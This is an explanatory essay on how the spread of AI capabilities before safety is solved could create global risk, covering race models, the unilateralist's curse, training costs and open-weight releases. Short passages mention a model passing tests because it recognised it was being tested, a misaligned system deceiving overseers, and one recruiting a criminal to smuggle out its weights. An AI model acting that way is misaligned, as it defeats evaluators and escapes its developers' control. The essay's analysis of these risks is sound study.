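# How unsolved AI safety problems become global security risks as AI capabilities spread

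## What is the argument?

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through faults in the systems or through the people who use them. Many AI safety researchers work on general-purpose systems, which can write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. A few developers, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable of these systems, and others follow behind. Some researchers fear that if the others catch up too soon, many developers will be able to build very powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe or hard to misuse. A few careless or hostile developers could then cause global damage.

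### The basic terms

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between units are called the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes how training sets these weights. The developer feeds the network large amounts of data, and when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Fine-tuning is a later, lighter round of training in which someone adapts an existing model to a particular task using extra data. Nobody writes out the model's behaviour as instructions, which is one reason developers cannot always predict what a new model will do.

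Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing. Running a large model still takes expensive hardware. So it matters who has the file. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets users in through an interface, where it can watch for abuse and shut accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can then download, run and modify the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern, since the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse the release.

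Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations that never came up in training. A system that does what its user intends may still need safeguards, because the user may intend serious harm.

### Six steps

The argument has the following premises and conclusion. An "actor" here is anyone who can use an AI system, such as a company, a government, a criminal group or, in the extreme case, one person.

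1. Some deployments of AI could do harm on a global scale.
2. A minority of the actors able to make such a deployment, perhaps a single one, would be enough to bring the harm about.
3. Some actors will have reason to deploy unsafely.
4. People learn how to build a powerful system before they learn how to build it safely.
5. Soon after one developer gains a capability, many others gain it too.
6. There will therefore be a period in which many actors can cause a catastrophe and some of them have reason to take the risk.

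BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, combined these ideas in a short teaching text. The course reading list, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), lists it as "Avoiding Extreme Global Vulnerability as a Core AI Governance Problem", dated 2022. BlueDot Impact presents the text as a synthesis of scattered earlier writing and credits the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord; the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Eliezer Yudkowsky; the political scientist Allan Dafoe; and Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on risk for a philanthropic foundation. One borrowed idea is the conjecture in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes far better at prevention.

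The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which BlueDot Impact illustrates with two cases. A single organisation might deploy a highly capable AI that pursues goals nobody intended, or many businesses, though still a small share of the total, might deploy somewhat less capable systems with the same defect. According to the researchers whose views BlueDot Impact is summarising, either could cause humanity to permanently lose power over its own future, even if the organisations responsible had good intentions. In a third case, one actor uses AI to make a weapon, such as an engineered pathogen, and releases it. In all three cases, the caution of everyone else is not enough to prevent the harm.

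### Why would anyone deploy unsafely?

The first two premises imply a security risk only if some actors capable of causing a catastrophe cannot be relied on to refrain. BlueDot Impact describes four incentives that make this likely.

The simplest cause is misjudgment. The consequences of deploying an AI system are hard to assess, so if many organisations are making that assessment, some will conclude that a dangerous system is safe. A company might release a model that passed every test only because it recognised that it was being tested. BlueDot Impact adds that it is easy to be overconfident when the case for danger is complex and theoretical and concerns a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

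Winner-take-all competition puts pressure even on developers who understand the danger well. If the first organisation to deploy advanced AI expects enormous gains and its rivals expect nothing, a laboratory in second place might skip a three-month safety review because it would lose everything anyway by finishing late. The underlying commitment problem is that the leader could reduce the pressure to race by promising to share its winnings, but has no way to make that promise believable.

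Externalities are harms that fall on someone other than the person who causes them. An actor that cuts corners to deploy first gets all the benefits but bears only a small part of the added global risk. This already happens on a small scale when a firm earns money from an image generator while the people in the faked intimate pictures suffer the harm.

The race to the bottom is a feedback loop that grows out of the other incentives. A government that expects a hostile rival to deploy a badly tested military AI may rush out its own half-tested system first, reasoning that its own is less dangerous. The rival can reason the same way and cut further corners. Even an actor who understands all the risks and cares about them can find it sensible to hurry. BlueDot Impact concedes that such an actor might foresee the spiral and stay out of it, but gives several reasons why it might not. The actor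 may lack the foresight, gamble that the rival will not respond, want to show resolve before a negotiation, or have political uses for even a brief lead. It may also be so close to deployment that no rival has time to overtake it.

It is fairly well established that these pressures lead to more risk-taking, but much less clear how much more. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft paper on competition between states, describes a long-standing literature documenting that externalities and competition increase risk-taking. It adds that researchers had not adequately studied when the effect is severe and when it is mild, for instance how it varies with an actor's position in the race. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 report, write cautiously that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk *may* fall behind firms that put speed first, and that a firm can lose market share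 by holding back a release for more testing. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is blunter in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He warns that the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, is driving corner-cutting and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or war.

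### Late safety and early spread

Incentives alone would produce a few bad decisions. BlueDot Impact names two other factors that would increase the opportunities for them.

The first part of the argument is delayed safety. Many industries learned to make a product long before they learned to make it safe; carmakers, for example, sold cars for decades before they fitted seat belts. With AI the delay may be unavoidable, because researchers may need the risky systems themselves to develop and test solutions to the safety problems. Too little effort also went into safety, at least in 2024. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were on safety, and argued that the field's open problems, unlike many capability problems, would not be solved by more computing power.

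Rapid diffusion is the other factor. BlueDot Impact's example is GPT-3, a language model of unprecedented size that OpenAI announced in 2020. About a year later, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released a model of comparable size, and within another half-year roughly six developers, including some in South Korea and Israel, had done the same. This is weak evidence because size is a poor measure of ability, and BlueDot Impact itself reports that some researchers think the Chinese models were mostly replications and performed significantly worse. Measuring the lag between developers properly requires comparing what their models can do.

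The conclusion depends on how these two factors compare, a point that a little arithmetic makes clearer than BlueDot Impact's prose does. Let *S* be the safety delay, the time between knowing how to build a powerful system and knowing how to build it safely at acceptable cost. Let *D* be the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and its availability to many actors. Many actors then hold the dangerous capability from time *D* onwards, and protection arrives at time *S* at the earliest. The high-risk period lasts

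*S* − *D*, if *S* is greater than *D*.

With a safety delay of three years and a diffusion lag of one year, the world spends two years in the high-risk period. If the capability took four years to spread, there would be no such period, although the pioneer alone could still do harm during the first three years. The argument therefore needs both a long safety delay and fast diffusion. The formula is too optimistic in assuming that everyone adopts the safe method as soon as it exists. BlueDot Impact expects risk to fall soon after the delay ends, because fewer people would be tempted to use unsafe AI and safe AI could help protect society. It proposes responses, from slowing the spread to speeding up safety research, that are meant to shorten the period, reduce the number of actors in it or weaken their incentives.

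The argument does not require alignment to be extraordinarily hard, as BlueDot Impact points out. It also holds if alignment is fairly easy but researchers solve it too late.

### Accidents and misuse

BlueDot Impact wrote mainly about accidents, in which an actor unintentionally deploys a harmful system, but added in parentheses that most of the reasoning also applies to deliberate misuse. The two cases share a structure but need different remedies.

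In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary and takes actions that it "knows", in a very broad sense, the developer did not intend. For example, it might give confident answers that survive its overseers' scrutiny even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. They treat ordinary mistakes separately, such as an AI overloading a power line because it had no record that the line needed maintenance, and expect standard safety engineering to make severe harm from such mistakes much less likely. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. For example, a misaligned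 system could recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights.

A well-meaning team can still build a misaligned system, because the reward signal in training usually captures only part of what the developer wants and the training data never cover every situation. Premise 3 depends on misjudgment and racing for accidents of this sort, but hardly at all for misuse, because some people already want to do great harm. For misuse, the harder premise to support is premise 1, which requires the model to give those people an ability they did not have before.

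So solving alignment would end the safety delay for accidents, but the delay could continue for misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, and that aligned AGI would itself create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse because it does what its user wants. They think that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but that techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) focuses almost entirely on this second kind of risk. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superhuman AI would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control. He observes that many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is nothing to fear.

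A reader can therefore accept one half of the argument and reject the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three views of AI's future that shape policy debate. People who regard much of the talk about AI as a "mirage" would presumably reject premise 1. Those who see AI as a powerful but "normal technology" still worry about more actors gaining AI capabilities, which is the misuse half of the argument. The fear of losing control over AI systems is found mainly among people who hold the "autonomous power" view, that AI may come to act independently and at a superhuman level.

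### Which premises can evidence settle?

Premise 5 is empirical, because one can measure the time between a capability's first appearance and its arrival elsewhere. Premise 4 is empirical as a description of the present. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that computer scientists could not yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system would avoid specific harmful behaviours. The claim that the delay will persist for later and stronger systems is a forecast. Premise 3 is partly theoretical and partly empirical, because its account of incentives comes from economic theory, while developers' actual conduct can be observed.

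Premise 1 has real-world evidence for smaller harms, since criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. For a global catastrophe, it rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Premise 2 is the most theoretical of the five, because it concerns how much damage one actor could do against everyone else's defences with tools that may not exist yet. The uncertainty in all five premises carries over to the conclusion, which also holds only if the safety delay is longer than the diffusion lag.

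## Why would more developers mean more danger?

An extra developer can add to the danger in two ways. It is one more party that might make a fatal mistake, and its presence may push the others to take bigger risks. Philosophers and economists have studied both effects with fairly simple models. Neither effect matters much, though, unless a single failure can do damage that everyone else can't prevent or undo.

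### When one failure is enough

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than careful policy. His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the imaginary world, secrecy fails because other scientists soon rediscover the method, and hundreds of people with unconnected motives each destroy a city.

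The vulnerable world hypothesis predicts devastation only if the world stays in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", where states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. There is also no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic.

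Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if governance stays as it is. He sees a range of positions between the two and thinks that many disputes about existential risk arise because people hold different positions in that range. Physics alone will not determine which view is right, because the answer also depends on accidents of history. For example, how dangerous a new virus is depends on the immune systems it happens to encounter.

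Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The AI versions in the table are illustrations, except for the race between developers, which he mentions himself.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | A possible AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can carry it out | Nuclear bombs made from common materials | A freely available model helps anyone build a weapon |
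| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that disarms the enemy | Rival developers launch systems before they are safe |
| 2b | Many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Many firms each hand a little more control to unreliable systems |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A system that passed every test turns out to be catastrophic |

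The number of actors matters more for some types than for others. A single careful, well-meaning developer can trigger a hidden Type-0 danger, so additional developers add little risk. In a Type-2a race, two rivals may be enough. For Type 1, the number of people with access is crucial, but the more harm each can do, the fewer it takes. Bostrom imagines a world where a semi-skilled team of five could build one small nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to be gone within a few years.

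### The arithmetic of many developers

Suppose each of *n* developers has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in some period, and that one developer's failure has no bearing on another's. The chance that all of them avoid catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1%, the result is 4.9% for 5 developers, 39.5% for 50 and 99.3% for 500. Nobody has measured *p*, and the 1% only illustrates how fast small individual risks add up.

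Misjudgment alone could produce a *p* well above 1%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want the best for everyone and can each take some step without the others' consent. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. The paper calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

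In the model, the step has a true value *V* that nobody knows. Each agent estimates it with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. The risk grows even though no agent is selfish or inclined to optimism, because the most favourable estimate decides what happens, and that estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

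Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would fit this pattern closely, because any one holder could do it and nobody could reverse it. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder when others can undo a mistake, although undoing it still uses resources. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

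Some historical evidence points the other way. Bostrom and colleagues concede that more deference to the group might not have improved the past, since much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most people with his clearance would presumably have voted against it. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have offset the curse in earlier centuries. The historical record is also a poor guide to irreversible global mistakes, because civilisation survived every past case.

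### What weakens the result

The 99.3% figure depends heavily on the assumption that developers fail independently. AI developers copy one another's methods and sometimes build on the same open-weight models, so many of their failures would have a common cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a popular training method is dangerous. If it is, each developer who uses it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it is not, nobody does. Each developer's overall risk is still 1%, but with 50 developers the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.9% instead of 39.5%, and it can never exceed 10% however many join. But if the method is dangerous, about five of the 50 developers fail in the same period, and several failures together are harder to contain than one.

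Developers also differ in how careful they are. If 49 of them each have a risk of 0.1% and the last has a risk of 30%, the total is about 33%. Without the careless one, it would be under 5%. Uneven risks give a slightly higher total than equal risks with the same average. They also mean that the number of developers can be a poor guide to the total risk. In this example, stopping ten of the careful developers would lower the total by less than one percentage point.

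Containment, in which others stop a failure before it becomes global, can help a great deal. If it works nine times out of ten, the effective *p* falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 50 developers pose about the same danger as five would without containment. The remaining developers could also become more careful after an early failure that does limited damage. How often containment would succeed depends mostly on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

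### How competition changes the risk

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but developers choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

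A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

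- Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, compared with letting an equally careful rival win, is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

The teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. It gives

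*s* = *μ*/(*en*), and a probability of disaster of 1 − *μ*/(*en*),

as long as *μ* is less than *en*. Above that point every team takes full precautions. Extra teams raise the risk because they shrink the expected loss. A team with many rivals would probably have lost anyway, so it gives up little by gambling.

More information about teams' capabilities usually raises the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader is less careful when its lead is small, so close races are dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2.

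| What the teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but extra teams lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This happens because only weak teams take safety risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the better of two.

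In the model, only the single winner can cause a disaster. In the argument about diffusion, the losers soon have the same capability and can deploy it too. The two effects then combine, since rivalry raises each developer's *p* and diffusion raises *n*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how state officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is lagging behind a rival. When several powers reason this way, the result is "global Russian roulette". If three powers each accepted an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 27%.

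Later models give more mixed results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each gains commercially from reaching more capable AI early, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them have at stake. In the main example, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 4.1%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a published scenario, so the example illustrates how competition can increase danger but does not estimate the actual danger.

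In Gan's model, adding companies makes each company race harder if the total hazard at a given research effort stays the same. If each company instead adds its own hazard, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

Gan's result on openness weakens the simple argument that more developers mean more danger. If every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research created. They would then slow to the pace of the common rule. As Gan admits, real releases arrive late and leave things out. Rivals abroad can also use them. His model covers only the danger of losing control of AI, so it doesn't count the help that openness would give to people who want to misuse it.

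Companies sometimes pause instead of racing in these models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two companies that can each pause or develop at any speed up to a maximum. When they are equally advanced, they pause if their capabilities are only a little beyond what is safe, and race if their capabilities are far beyond it. Faster progress on safety and a greater danger of disaster both make pausing more likely. But the companies may still race even if safety progresses almost as fast as the maximum speed of development.

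*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this kind of game on real people. Participants chose between safe development and faster but riskier development, in three treatments with different maximum risks. The paper reports that being behind drove the unsafe choices, which fits the version of the race model in which weak teams gamble. However, participants risked only their own rewards, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when most of the harm would fall on others.

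### How long the danger lasts

These probabilities grow with time, so the length of the high-risk period matters as much as the number of developers in it. That length is the safety delay *S* minus the diffusion lag *D*. Suppose that 50 developers have the capability after 12 months and that safe methods arrive after 30, so the high-risk period lasts 18 months. If each developer without safe methods has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one during the period is 53%. If the capability took 24 months to spread, or safe methods arrived after 18, the period would last 6 months and the chance would be 22%. These figures leave out the small risk from the pioneer before the others catch up.

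This reasoning applies better to accidents than to misuse. A developer who fears an accident has a reason to adopt a safe method once it is cheap enough, but a terrorist does not. For misuse, *S* must therefore mean the time until defences such as vaccines, repaired software or controls on laboratory supplies are in place. If defences took 60 months in the example above, the high-risk period for misuse would last 48 months instead of 18. Bostrom allows for a worse case, in which no protective technology is possible and the world stays vulnerable permanently.

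For accidents, the relevant *n* is the number of organisations that build or deploy powerful systems, but for misuse it is the number of people who can get a system to help them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. If a million people had a tool with which any one of them could devastate the world, and one in a million on average would use it that way, the chance of at least one attempt would be 63%. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%, because a new weapon might need hundreds of attackers or just one.

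A group may want to kill millions of people but be far from able to do it. The main example in *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. Some members had scientific training, and according to one historian police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that superhuman AI would supply the competence that such groups have lacked. As AI improves, their attempts could become more likely to end in catastrophe.

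Nielsen concludes that alignment work alone does not protect a vulnerable world. One company might build a superhuman AI that refuses dangerous requests, but armies, intelligence agencies and criminals can adapt the same techniques to build systems without those restrictions. He also thinks restrictions are inherently harder to build than raw ability, because people disagree about where to draw the line, whereas understanding the world is a well-defined goal. Alignment work may also bring the danger sooner. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method that came out of alignment research, made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success helped set off the race for more powerful systems.

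This last claim is the most debatable part of Nielsen's argument. He is uncertain about it, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong to think that alignment researchers at the large companies are doing harm. He also accepts that keeping control of very powerful AI may well be useful, and compares it to arm strength for an Olympic swimmer, which is probably necessary but harmful as the sole aim. The weaker claim, that alignment is not sufficient, needs much less support, because it follows if some actors would choose a harmful system and nobody can stop them from getting one.

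### Would fewer developers be safer?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge so that there are fewer developers, but this may not reduce the danger if the remaining developers become more dangerous. A single developer with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe is about as dangerous as five independent developers with a 1% chance each. A company or government without rivals would feel less pressure to rush, but nobody could easily stop it from abusing its power. Nielsen objects to safety strategies that concentrate power in AI companies, because these strategies depend on the organisations racing to build superhuman AI not being corrupted by it. He would put more effort into governance and defences outside those companies.

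Having many developers also brings some protection, because competitors can expose one another's faults and open publication lets more people work on countermeasures. Nielsen grants that societies have mostly allowed new technologies and fixed problems as they appeared, and that this worked well for thousands of innovations. But this approach works only when damage is slow or limited enough for others to respond. Competitors can do little about a fast, irreversible failure unless they detect it before deployment.

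Another option is to keep many developers but have them make fewer decisions independently. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could each take a risky step hold a majority vote and abide by the result. In their model, this removes most of the losses from the curse. They cite the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to halt certain genetic engineering experiments until they could discuss the dangers. The halt held until a conference produced guidelines the next year. This is harder between countries. If each state follows only its own laws, the most permissive state decides what happens. Requiring every state to consent creates the same curse in reverse, because a single state can then block a useful agreement.

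Bostrom's own general remedies are far more drastic. To protect against individuals, states would need to be able to detect and stop almost any preparation for mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI watches the recordings for suspicious activity. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. To protect against states, the world would need an authority strong enough to settle disputes over vital interests. He argues that waiting until a danger is in plain view may be too late, because treaties can take decades and a dangerous discovery may give only days of warning.

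Such surveillance could do more harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despots crush opposition, and that a world government in the wrong hands might leave no rival society to show that things could be better. Even a system that stayed switched off would be there for a future tyrant to use. He suggests technical protections, such as requiring several independent parties to approve each use, but does not claim that they would work in practice. He also does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers overall.

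That judgment depends largely on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true, and nobody has a good estimate. Universal surveillance would be hard to justify based on a mere possibility, but narrower measures require less certainty. Bostrom suggests that it might be prudent to start with these, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials, checking the backgrounds of people who work with them, and limiting DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored suppliers.

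## How fast do AI capabilities spread, and by what routes?

For open-weight models, most measurements from 2026 put the diffusion lag at four to seven months. Whether it stays that short depends on how capabilities spread between developers. Some routes depend on the first developer publishing something or failing to protect it. Others work even if every developer keeps its secrets, because training gets cheaper for everyone.

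### Falling costs

In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection of photographs, cost more than $1,000. By 2021, it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how this trend affects developers with different budgets.

A developer invests *i* dollars in training. Hardware turns the money into a number of calculations, *b* = *f*_h(*i*), and algorithms turn the calculations into performance, *p* = *f*_a(*b*). Together, this gives

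*p* = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*)).

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do once its performance is high enough, such as writing working software. A capability can appear suddenly even though performance rises smoothly.

Training an AI model to a given level of capability gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of calculations a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the calculations needed for image recognition about every nine months. If both trends held for three years, a dollar would buy 2.8 times as many calculations and the task would need one-sixteenth as many. The cost of a $100 million training run would therefore fall by a factor of 45, to about $2.2 million.

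Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the most money move further ahead. Small developers can therefore match the leaders' earlier performance while remaining behind them.

Suppose three developers have fixed training budgets of $100 million, $10 million and $100,000, and at first none can afford to train a model with a particular dangerous capability. If costs fall at the rates above, the second developer can train one about 22 months after the first, and the third about five and a half years after the first. By then the first developer has much stronger models, perhaps with new dangerous capabilities that nobody else has.

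Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at the developers that spend the most, and spread from there. This would give governments a few companies to watch and everyone else some time to prepare. But a developer that doesn't test thoroughly can release a model without noticing everything it can do, so some of that time may pass before anyone knows a dangerous capability exists.

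There may also be exceptions in biology. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological models could help someone develop a weapon even without a large training budget. A small laboratory could then be the first to have that capability.

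### Where the cost model breaks down

The performance effect weakens when there is a ceiling on useful performance. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so bigger budgets have improved them very little since. Once the leaders reach such a ceiling, cheaper training lets everyone else catch up. This matters for weapons because an attacker may need only a fixed level of capability. A defender with a better model would not necessarily have an advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

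Other factors that the model leaves out lengthen the leaders' advantage. The example assumes fixed budgets, but leading developers have greatly increased theirs. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Leading companies also keep some algorithms secret and sometimes design their own chips, so they get more for each dollar than smaller rivals do.

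The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. Combined with the trend in chip prices, the slow end of that interval would make the same performance about 140 times cheaper after five years, and the fast end would make it more than 14,000 times cheaper.

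Training efficiency seems to be improving too slowly to explain how quickly some recent models caught up. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with about 33 septillion calculations (a septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). It estimates 4.2 septillion for DeepSeek-V3.2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released nine months later. DeepSeek's model used about an eighth of the computing power but scored higher on Epoch AI's general index of capability. If training efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, an eightfold improvement should take more than two years.

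The estimates could be wrong, algorithms may have improved faster than the older studies found, or the index may overstate the capabilities of DeepSeek's model. But Pilz and colleagues also assume in their model that developers can use only what they train themselves. In practice, followers can use a good deal of other people's work.

### Published methods and released weights

A developer that knows how a rival built its system can skip many failed experiments. The leading companies have become much less willing to share this information. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected the leading companies' later advances to spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs.

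Companies that release open-weight models still publish a lot of technical detail. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026 along with a technical report and some of the software behind the model, including code that speeds up its calculations and tools for running AI agents at scale. Moonshot AI claims that the new design gets 2.5 times as much capability from the same computing power. If that means other developers could match a model's performance with 40% of the computing power, adopting the design would give them about 11 months' worth of algorithmic progress at the rate Kembery cites.

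Releasing a model's weights spreads capabilities further than cheaper training does, because recipients don't have to train anything. Cheaper training adds developers gradually, starting with the richest, while a release gives everyone the model on the same day. The argument about misuse therefore depends mainly on how soon someone releases a sufficiently capable open-weight model. After that, the number of other companies that could train one matters much less.

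How quickly capabilities reach open-weight models depends partly on companies' business decisions. Epoch AI's data include open-weight models from American companies as well as from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. OpenAI chose to keep its open-weight model well behind its closed one. It released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, and gpt-oss-120b scored about nine points lower on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba has released many open-weight models but offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an interface. If the other Chinese companies did the same with their best models, the lag for the general public would grow, even if the companies themselves were catching up.

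### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model through its public interface and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Keeping the stronger model's weights secret does not prevent this, since the developer needs only the answers.

The method can work well. Kembery describes how Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on textbook-style questions written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The models matched or beat some others about twice their size on benchmarks (standard tests of ability).

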